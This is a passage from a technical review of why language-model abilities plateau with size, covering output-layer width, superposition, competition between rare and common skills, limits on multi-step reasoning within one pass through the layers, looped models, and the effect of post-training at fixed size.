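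The dispute matters most to people who design new output layers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes a second prediction path to ease both problems. Someone who only has scores from models of several sizes needs to know only that both experiments found a higher loss with a lower-rank output layer.

### Which models are narrow enough

The table gives the widths of some current models, as listed by Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*.

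| Model | Width |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 5,120 |

Only the first two models have widths below 1,000, and the next two are just above it. If the threshold from older models still holds, the output layer could noticeably lower scores in models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Width matters more here than parameter count, and it varies between models of similar size. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, is almost twice as wide as Gemma 3 1B. Lower scores at the smallest sizes would make the start of a family's curve steeper, but they would not produce a plateau in the dense Qwen3 models between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which are all at least four times as wide as the threshold.

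Qwen2.5 also shows that a model can improve without becoming wider. Its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models both pass vectors of width 5,120 between layers, yet the larger one scores about 7 points higher on BeyondBench. The extra parameters must be in additional layers or in larger blocks within each layer. Width evidently did not limit the smaller model's score.

### Superposition

Width also limits how much a vector inside the model can record about the text. Researchers call a recorded property, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", a feature, and usually picture it as a direction in space. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can nevertheless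 represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Some of the directions then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, an error called interference.

Even a single number can represent two features if they rarely occur together. If one feature pushes the number up and the other pushes it down, a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. This fails only when both are present, because they at least partly cancel.

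The number of features that fit in a given width, such as 4,096, depends on how the network reads and combines them. According to Shi and colleagues, reading every combination with one linear map takes a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. A more elaborate search for the few features present can work with a width roughly proportional to that number. Combining stored features into new ones can take more width than storing the results.

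Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition explains why loss falls as a power of model size. They trained a toy network to compress up to 10,240 features into a much shorter vector and then recover them, and controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest. Its loss was proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features, so the shape of the loss curve depended on how quickly frequency fell from common features to rare ones.

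With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two unrelated directions in d dimensions averages about 1/d, so doubling the width halved the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on size was proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 of the toy network. They also estimated that parameter count in the Chinchilla models grew as width to the power 2.52. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters makes a model 2.5 times as wide, which would divide the interference by the same factor. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the same increase divides the parameter term by 2.2, so the two roughly agree.

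This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured overlaps only between the token vectors of the output layer, not between features in the middle of the model. Larger models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss from having too few layers could fall at a similar rate. If superposition does drive the scaling law, gains should shrink gradually as models get wider rather than stop at a particular width.

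More data doesn't necessarily remove the error caused by a narrow vector. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a simple model that predicts each word from only the previous one and represents words by fixed random vectors. They found that part of its error shrinks as the data grow, but the rest can remain unless the vector width reaches the number of distinct words in the data. Language models learn their token vectors instead of keeping them fixed, so they should make better use of a given width.

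### Estimates of representational capacity

Guha tries to turn superposition into a count of the directions available in each model. The method starts with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. It measures the similarity of each pair by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle. The mean similarity plus two standard deviations gives ε, an estimate of how much overlap the model tolerates. A formula then estimates the largest number of directions, k, that can fit in d dimensions with no overlap greater than ε. Its simpler version is

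k = d · e^(dε²/1.293)

The published estimates come from a version with four fitted constants. For two Llama models of equal width, the two versions give these results:

| Model | Width | ε | Published estimate | Estimate from the simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.0996 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10³¹ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.0441 | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁹ |

The published estimate for Llama 2 is about 190 million times the one for Llama 3.1, although Llama 3.1 is generally the stronger model. The whole difference comes from ε, which is only 2.3 times as large in Llama 2, but the formula squares it and puts it in an exponent.

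The choice of formula matters even more. Both versions fit Guha's simulations of up to 32,000 vectors almost perfectly, but they disagree by 15 orders of magnitude when extrapolated far beyond that number for Llama 2 70B. The meaning of ε also changes between the simulations, where it is the largest overlap between any two vectors, and a real model, where about 2 percent of token pairs would exceed it if the similarities followed a bell curve. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would be more than 10 million pairs.

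The estimates don't track ability within a family either. They fall from 120 million directions in Qwen2.5 7B to 15 million in the 14-billion-parameter model, which is wider and scores higher on BeyondBench. Gemma 3 270M, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, where a narrow vector is most likely to matter, have no estimate because their token vectors overlap too much. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and recommends the measure for comparing models. Given these results, the measure isn't a sound basis for deciding whether a plateau comes from width.

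### Why small models skip rare skills

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a small model cannot learn some of what a large model learns, however much text it sees. Chinchilla's loss is 0.24 above that of an ideal predictor, and a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters would have a larger gap even after unlimited training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. The exponents they quote differ from those published for the loss, but the published ones support the same conclusion. They mainly ask which part of the data the smaller model fails to learn, and why.

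They start with a network that is simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns a mixture of tasks, each of which needs certain features. A feature's strength is the amount by which learning it lowers the task's loss. All the tasks share one layer of width N, which compresses the input to N numbers, and each task has its own output. The features are at right angles to one another, so learning a feature for one task doesn't help with another. Each feature has a utility:

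utility = task frequency × feature strength

Here, task frequency means the task's share of the training data. Huang and colleagues prove that the network reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility, because keeping a feature lowers the average loss by exactly its utility and a layer of width N has room for only N independent directions. A task's own loss is the sum of the strengths of its missing features.

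Suppose a common task makes up 92 percent of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Their utilities are 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058. A rare task makes up the other 8 percent and has one feature of strength 1, which gives it a utility of 0.08. The rare feature ranks fourth, so a network needs a width of at least 4 to learn the rare task.

If the rare task's share doubles to 16 percent, its feature has a utility of 0.16. The utilities of the common task's features fall to 0.84, 0.21, 0.093 and 0.053. The rare feature now ranks third, so a width of 3 is enough to include it.

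| Loss | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all data, rare share 8% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Rare task alone, rare share 8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all data, rare share 16% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Rare task alone, rare share 16% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At either share, the average loss falls with every added dimension, while the rare task's loss stays flat and then drops all at once. The network learns the rare task at width 3 if that task's share exceeds 10 percent, and at width 4 if it exceeds about 6 percent. However, increasing the rare task's share at width 3 causes its feature to displace the common task's third feature, which raises the common task's loss from 0.06 to 0.17.

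The same rule applies to difficult tasks. If a task depends on many weak features, each feature has low utility, so the network may learn some of them only at large widths, even if the task is fairly common. When Huang and colleagues varied difficulty as well as frequency, they found that utility still predicted the loss, but frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proves that a similar threshold exists for a model trained on a small, fact-rich dataset mixed with ordinary web text. Training should assign capacity to whichever source lowers the loss most per unit of capacity, so the fact-rich data become worth learning only above a certain model size or share of the mixture. Below that threshold, adding a little of this data may not help.

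### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The network of width 3 could represent the rare feature. It fails to keep it because training on the common task repeatedly pushes it out. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a network of width 1 and two tasks. The network has a single direction to set, at an angle θ from the common task's feature. Each rare example turns the direction away from the common feature, and each common example turns it back. When θ is small, G common examples in a row reduce it to about

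θ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of each training step. If η is 0.01, 82 percent of the angle remains after 10 common examples, 14 percent after 100 and almost nothing after 500. When the next rare example arrives, the network has to start again.

A wider network avoids this because it can learn the common tasks almost completely. The gradient from those tasks depends on the remaining error, so it weakens once they are well learned. The network then retains what it learned from one rare example until the next, and the progress accumulates.

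This mechanism could also explain why text about rarely mentioned people reduced the storage of useful facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, while repetitive text did not. A model soon learns repeated text, so the gradient from it should shrink. Text about new people keeps producing errors, so it continues to change the parameters.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a mixture of 32 tasks. When every task had a single feature of equal strength, the theory predicted, for example, that a model would need a width of 10 to learn the tenth most common task. The measured widths matched the predictions almost perfectly. In the main experiment, the tasks had several features, and the researchers extended training from 100,000 to 1 million steps. Tasks that didn't fit at a given width still did not improve.

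They also varied the spacing of rare examples, without changing the total number, by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained most of it, so the number of examples alone can't explain the difference.

### Injecting rare tasks into OLMo models

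The next experiments used OLMo, an open model family with published training data. Huang and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text.

| Name | Parameters | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7 million | 64 | 8 |
| 20M | 29 million | 192 | 16 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1B | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 16 |
| 4B | 4.7 billion | 4,096 | 16 |

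The four larger models have the same depth, which makes this a better test of width than most released families allow. However, the blocks inside each layer also grow, so total storage rises with width.

The researchers invented two tasks that ordinary text was very unlikely to contain. They chose 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict one of two label tokens, depending on whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the addition task, it had to predict the token whose value was the sum of the two, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The researchers trained the model on half of them and used the other half to test whether it had learned the rule. Guessing would score about 50 percent on comparison and 1 percent on addition.

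The injected examples ranged in frequency from about 1,000 in every batch of 1,024 text sequences to one every ten batches. Training lasted about 50,000 batches, so a model saw each training example about ten times at one example per batch, and about once at one every ten batches.

Larger models reached high test accuracy at lower frequencies than smaller ones. Huang and colleagues show the accuracies as a colour map without numbers, so the gain in points from one size to the next is unclear. On addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies went from memorising the training examples to solving new ones.

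The loss curves show that model size mattered more when comparison examples were rarer. With roughly 10 to 100 of these examples per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the injected task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, though larger models needed less data to get there. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. The larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same training compute.

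The researchers also varied the spacing of examples here, injecting 1 every batch, 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task.

### Evidence from inside the OLMo models

Larger models also represented the injected tasks more clearly. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found one direction in the first layer that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. Replacing its value with the value from another example changed the model's answer as expected 96 percent of the time. The ordering was clearer in larger models and when the task was more frequent.

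Huang and colleagues looked for overwriting in the part of the first layer that mattered most for the comparison task. They measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would improve the task. A value near 0 means that learning from ordinary text neither helps nor harms the task. The cosine was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. When a batch included injected examples, the cosine between its full gradient and the task's gradient was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, it varied widely from batch to batch even with these examples.

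These measurements are consistent with less overwriting in larger models, but some of the difference follows from geometry. The typical size of the cosine between two random vectors shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. The 1B model is 10.7 times as wide as the 20M model, so random gradients would have cosines about 3.3 times smaller if the comparison used the same number of neurons in each. The observed spread of cosines is 4.5 times smaller. Wider models may therefore have less interference largely because unrelated gradients are less likely to overlap by chance, and only partly because the models have learned their common tasks better. Both effects would help a model keep a rare skill, but only the second follows from the theorem about utility.

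Huang and colleagues describe the OLMo results as supporting evidence rather than a complete account of scaling. They did not test larger models or models trained on far more text than usual. They chose frequencies similar to those of tasks in OLMo's training data, and much rarer tasks might behave differently. They varied only frequency in these runs, because the difficulty of a natural task is hard to define. A small model may also lag for other reasons, such as needing more examples or being unable to represent the solution.

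The experiments can't show whether a model of around 1 billion parameters would eventually learn the rare tasks if it trained for as long as small commercial models do. The 1B model was trained on only 164 tokens per parameter, compared with about 30,000 for the 4M model and about 60,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, a current commercial model. Results from the toy network suggest that extra training won't help with skills below the utility threshold, but the network's features never overlap and no feature serves two tasks. Real skills often share features, which could let a small model learn a rare skill with little extra width.

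Competition between skills could explain a plateau on a skill that is rare in the training data, even if the plateau ends at a larger model size. InternVL's flat scores on map questions might be an example, if few of its training examples required a map. Researchers could test this by counting those examples, or by training a second model of the same size with a larger share of them. If competition is the cause, the second model should score higher on map questions, though it may do worse on other skills. If the model is too narrow to represent the solution at all, adding examples won't help.

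## Limits on reasoning steps within one pass through the layers

A model may have stored two facts and still be unable to combine them. To choose a token, it passes vectors through its layers once, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A model that must answer without writing out its reasoning therefore has to complete every successive step within those layers.

### Two lookups in one pass

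To complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by reasoning, a model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then look up his mother, Lula. Wonder is the intermediate entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The early layers have to identify him in time for later layers to look up his mother.

The order of the layers that store the two facts also matters. Suppose that layer 20 holds the fact about the song and layer 10 holds the fact about the mother. By the time the model has identified Wonder, the vectors have passed layer 10 and can't go back. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that two facts placed uniformly at random among the layers would be in the right order half the time. By the same reasoning, three facts would be in order one time in 6 and four facts one time in 24. A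 model can improve these odds by storing some facts in more than one layer.

Larger models have more layers, but the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 51 times the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model but only 3.9 times the layers (126 versus 32). Most of the extra parameters go into width. If width and depth grow in proportion, doubling the number of layers takes eight times the parameters.

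Not every layer adds a useful step, either. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, explain that each layer in a standard transformer adds its result to a running total, which grows with depth, so later layers change it proportionally less. They compared two models with the same number of layers and training compute. In the standard model, the prediction was close to its final form by layer 20. The other model, which rescales the total at a few points and adds back the output of the early layers, reached that stage at layer 24.

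### A plateau in LLaMA-2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) searched for both lookups inside LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types.

For the first lookup, they compared each prompt with one that didn't describe the intermediate entity. They changed either the song, for example to "Thriller", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They then applied the output layer to the vector at the end of the description, partway through the model, to get a probability for the first token of "Stevie Wonder". If this probability was higher for the original prompt, they counted it as evidence that the model had found the singer.

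For the second lookup, they nudged that vector in the direction that made Wonder's name more probable. They then checked whether the model's final prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", and counted such a shift as evidence that the model uses the singer to find the answer. By chance, 50 percent of prompts would pass each test. The table shows the highest share of prompts that passed at any layer.

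| Evidence (percent of prompts) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, song changed | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| Finds the singer, relation changed | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Uses the singer | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The largest model has ten times the parameters of the smallest. Over that tenfold increase, the rates for finding the singer rose by 7 and 13 points, while the rate for using it fell by 3. When the song changed, both effects occurred together in up to 46 percent of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25 percent by chance, and this share didn't grow with model size. When the relation changed, the share rose with size from 38 to 43 percent.

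These figures measure how often an effect goes in the expected direction, not accuracy or the strength of the effect, so a larger model could use the singer more strongly but no more often. Yang and colleagues also tracked only one layer at a time and only the first token of each name, and they acknowledge that a model may combine facts by other routes. The averages also hide large differences between types of prompt. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second effect appeared over 80 percent of the time at every model size.

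### Correct answers without shortcuts

A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), measured whether 41 models from nine families answer multi-hop questions correctly. One example is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model could get it right just because her name often appears near that country's.

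The researchers excluded such shortcuts by removing every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the subject left out, and scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts. GPT-4o answered 7.6 percent correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4 percent. Scores were about three times as high on a similar set without these safeguards, so earlier studies may have overestimated this ability.

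Larger models were slightly more accurate than smaller ones in all four families that the researchers compared. GPT-4o, for example, scored 6.7 points above GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points above Gemini 1.5 Flash. In LLaMA-2, by contrast, the evidence for the second lookup didn't grow at all with size.

The average is low almost entirely because the intermediate entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and GPT-4o answered only 5.7 percent of these correctly. It answered 84.5 percent correctly when the intermediate entity was a country. There are only 166 country questions, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Both kinds of question need two lookups in the same layers, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that related facts about countries appear together more often in the training data.

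### Facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues invented facts to control what the models had seen. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 such pairs, the training data also included two-step questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For another 243 pairs, the researchers used the two-step questions only for testing.

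All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and most combined them well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. To test whether the facts were stored in the wrong order, the researchers trained Llama's earlier layers on the marriages and its later layers on the birthplaces. This didn't help, so storage order can't be the only obstacle.

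They suggest that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. Learning whom Russ married trains it to produce the word "Hay", while learning where Hay was born trains it to read that word as input. The vector that produces the name may therefore not help the model recall Hay's birthplace.

Models did much better when they had learned one of the two facts in pre-training. For example, after Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes immediately name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the two-step questions correctly. It recalled the real-world fact about 65 percent of the time, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both. No document could have contained these answers, so this is strong evidence that models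 can perform two lookups in one pass. The study does not show how this ability changes with size.

### How many layers each step needs

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on an invented world where each person had an instructor, a teacher, an advisor and so on. The questions chained two, three or four of these relations. In one experiment, with 250 people and 10 relations, they varied the number of layers and gave every model enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

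| Accuracy (percent) | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| Three steps | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| Four steps | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

The models needed three layers to reach 90 percent for two steps, four for three steps and five for four steps. Removing layers also removes parameters, but a lack of storage can't explain the failures. This world contains about 15,000 bits of facts, which would fit in fewer than 10,000 parameters at 2 bits each, and a single layer of these models has about 7 million parameters.

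The researchers took a 12-layer model that had learned to answer four-step questions and replaced the vectors at one layer with vectors from a question that had a different intermediate person. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people had an effect in later layers. The model had learned to look up one person after another as the vectors moved through its layers.

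Yao and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of layers L needed for k steps satisfies

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits in each number, d the width and H the number of attention heads, which are the parallel parts of each attention component. At a fixed width, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps.

In the proof, the relations come before the person's name in the question, so the model's processing of them can't depend on the name. The four tokens from the name onwards receive information about the relations only through attention, which gives them at most 4LpdH bits. A chain of k relations can produce at least 1.5ᵏ different mappings from people to people, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. The bound follows because 4LpdH must be at least k/2. The proof assumes that the name doesn't affect which earlier tokens the model attends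 to, and it applies to a specially chosen set of relations.

In practice, the bound is extremely weak. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound allows a single layer to handle more than a million steps. The proof therefore can't explain why models struggle with two or three steps. The experiments are much better evidence that each extra step takes about one more layer, at least in small models trained on one task.

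By that measure, even the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B should be plenty for two steps. Training data may be a tighter limit. With 500 people and 20 relations, the 12-layer model needed 20,000 training questions for two steps, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. The exact growth rate is uncertain because the researchers tried only a few dataset sizes, and none below 20,000 for two steps.

Four-step questions required so much training data mainly because the number of possible chains grows 20-fold with each step. When the first two relations in every four-step question were fixed, 20,000 questions were enough. Training on shorter questions first also reduced the number of four-step questions needed from 2 million to 100,000.

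More parameters didn't make up for too little training data. In the smaller world, three GPT-2 sizes, the largest with 770 million parameters, all needed about 80,000 four-step training questions. With half as many, accuracy was 9 percent for the smallest model and 11 percent for the largest. All three models reached at least 96 percent with more data, so the low scores didn't reflect a capacity limit.

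### Newer models

Recent models can chain more facts than those of 2024. One question in a January 2026 test is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 percent. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5 percent. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

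Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so the test counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have raised its score, but this is less likely because the model failed on four-step questions.

The improvement can't be credited to parameter count alone. Google hasn't published the size or depth of Gemini 3 Pro, and its data and training also differ from those of older models. Newer models also don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored below Opus 4.

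The prompt also had a large effect on scores at fixed model size. The scores above for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 percent, and Opus 4's two-step score fell to 17 percent. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it can't lengthen the chain of layers, because information still moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The number of layers therefore wasn't the only limit on these models' scores.

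Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt supplied tables of all the facts. With the tables and the question repeated, it answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75 percent of the four-step ones. Its layers can evidently do several lookups in sequence when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling a fact from the parameters partway through a pass seems harder.

### Reusing the same layers

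A looped model sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. A model with 24 layers and four loops performs 96 layers of computation in sequence but stores the parameters of only 24. Zhu, Wang and colleagues built two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and trained them to use up to four loops (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025).

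They also ran controlled experiments on small models to separate storage from reasoning. On invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. Loops made a large difference when models had to evaluate each arithmetic expression at once. This task required learning the rules of arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and applying them many times within an expression.

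| Accuracy (percent) | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, used once | 75 | 30 | 11 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| 12 different layers | 94 | 94 | 35 |

The looped model did much better than the ordinary 3-layer model with the same number of parameters. It also beat the 12-layer model, which performs as many layers of computation but has about four times as many parameters in its layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a repeated procedure more easily if it has to learn it only once rather than separately in each layer. On three-step questions from Yao and colleagues' world, models with more loops also needed fewer training examples.

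Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified looped model can join links into chains of two, then four, then eight, so the number of loops it needs grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. However, the model's width has to be twice the number of entities, which would be impractical for the millions of entities in a real model's knowledge.

The evidence from the full Ouro models is harder to interpret. The 1.4-billion-parameter base model scores 41 percent on MMLU after one loop, 60 after two, and 67 after three or four. Zhu and colleagues stress that elementary mathematics gained far more than the global facts subject. But high school geography also rose from 44 to 82 percent, and government and politics from 39 to 80, and both subjects depend heavily on knowledge. A model trained to use four loops probably does poorly at almost everything after one, so these gains don't isolate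 reasoning as well as the small experiments do.

With further training in written reasoning, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 71.6 percent on the OlympiadBench competition problems, close to Qwen3-4B's 73.2 percent. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scores 76.4 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for Qwen3-8B. Four loops take about four times the computation of one, so looping saves memory more than computation. The families also differ in their training data.

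Adding loops after training doesn't keep raising scores. When the 2.6-billion-parameter model used eight loops instead of four, its OlympiadBench score fell from 76.4 to 39.3 percent.

A developer with plenty of fresh data and memory may be better off using separate layers than repeating the same ones. Chen and colleagues compared models that applied a block of layers twice with models that had two separate blocks. The looped models needed 6 to 8 percent more training compute to reach the same loss. But loss is an average over all text, so looped models could still do much better on problems that need many steps.

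### Writing out the steps

A model also reuses its layers when it writes out its reasoning. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. If Llama 3 8B writes ten tokens before its answer, it makes 11 passes through its 32 layers and can perform up to 352 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 126 for the 405-billion-parameter model if that model must answer at once.

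Writing out intermediate answers also removes the problem of storage order. Once the model has written "Stevie Wonder", the name becomes an ordinary input, and the model can look up his mother in any layer. This may be why GPT-4o's score on the shortcut-free questions rose from 7.6 to 92.8 percent when it wrote out its reasoning. Scores with written reasoning also rose much more with model size than scores without it. A family can therefore plateau on immediate answers while its larger models keep improving on problems they can work through in writing.

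A written step passes on much less information than a loop, which carries whole vectors forward. But a model can write as many steps as a problem needs, up to its length limit, while Ouro worked best near the number of loops it was trained with. Errors have more chances to build up in a long chain of written steps.

Neither method supplies a missing fact, so it helps to test each step of a question separately before choosing a remedy. If a model doesn't know who sang "Superstition", it may lack storage capacity, and a larger model or retrieval could help. If it knows both facts but combines them only when it writes them out, a larger model of the same design is an inefficient remedy, because depth grows slowly with size. If it still fails when it writes out its reasoning, a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause.

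If the Qwen3 models wrote out their working, as is usual on MATH, their flat scores on that test probably don't come from a shortage of layers. A shortage of layers is a more plausible cause of the plateau on the map questions in *OVO-S-Bench*, but it can explain only part of that plateau, because written reasoning helped only some of the models.

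## Keeping the size fixed and changing the training

A model that has reached a limit on storage, width or depth can't score higher until it gets more parameters or a different shape. To test whether a plateau is such a limit, developers can keep the size constant, change the data or the post-training, and measure the ability again. If the score jumps, the plateau was not a hard capacity limit, though there may still be one at a higher score. If the score doesn't move, a capacity limit remains possible but unproved, because a different change in training might have raised it.

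A jump in score also needs checking, because a model that saw the test questions in training scores higher without any gain in ability. If post-training teaches a model to write out its working, the jump shows that the model had enough parameters, but it may still have too few layers to answer immediately. Improving one skill can also weaken another, as in the toy network of Huang and colleagues.

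### Same problems, different solutions

Dang, Just and Jia ran a small, controlled version of this test in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026). They fine-tuned five Qwen models on competition problems for which two larger models had written solutions. They kept one solution per problem, either the most or the least probable under the student model before fine-tuning. The table gives the best score on MATH500 during five passes over the data.

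| Student (billions of parameters) | Most probable solutions (percent) | Least probable solutions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | 44 |
| 3 | 67 | 59 |
| 4 | 79 | 74 |
| 7 | 79 | 80 |
| 8 | 92 | 93 |

The choice of solutions changes the smallest model's score by 13 points and the largest model's by 1. It also changes how much size appears to help. From 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the slope is 47 points per tenfold increase in parameters with the probable solutions and 67 with the improbable ones.

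After one pass, the smallest model did 13 points worse when trained on the improbable solutions, and four more passes didn't narrow the gap. In one example it repeated the question and then a wrong answer. Dang and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity to learn from solutions far from their own. That is possible, but the student models also differ in their earlier training. The 7-billion-parameter model comes from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained specially for mathematics, and the 8-billion one comes from the newer Qwen3. Repeating the experiment with the 1.5-billion member of Qwen2.5-Math would help separate the effect of capacity from that of earlier training.

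### Thousands of models on one curve

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the effect of training across many more models. They took about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and tested about 2,400 others themselves, with releases up to March 2026. Many are variants that different people made by post-training the same base model. The leaderboard's last three months alone include 197 variants of Llama 3 8B. These variants share a size and a pre-training run, so differences between them come from what was done after pre-training.

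For each test, the researchers estimated the 98th percentile of the scores at a given amount of pre-training compute. They described it with a sigmoid:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the bottom of the curve, L its height, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2 percent of models lie above it.

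Zhang and colleagues avoided using the best score because it rises with the number of attempts and because one odd model can determine it. A variant of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, the benchmark's hardest problems, while the next best variant of the same base scored 8 percent. They don't try to establish the cause, but note that other developers usually reproduce real improvements. A jump at fixed size is therefore more convincing when a second model shows it too.

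At 10²⁴ operations, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens, the curves reach 83 percent on IFEval (following instructions), 54 on MATH Level 5, 56 on MMLU-Pro and 42 on GPQA.

To test whether newer training beats the older curves, the researchers divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against models from the next period. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning tests, BBH and MuSR, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models scored above the earliest curve.

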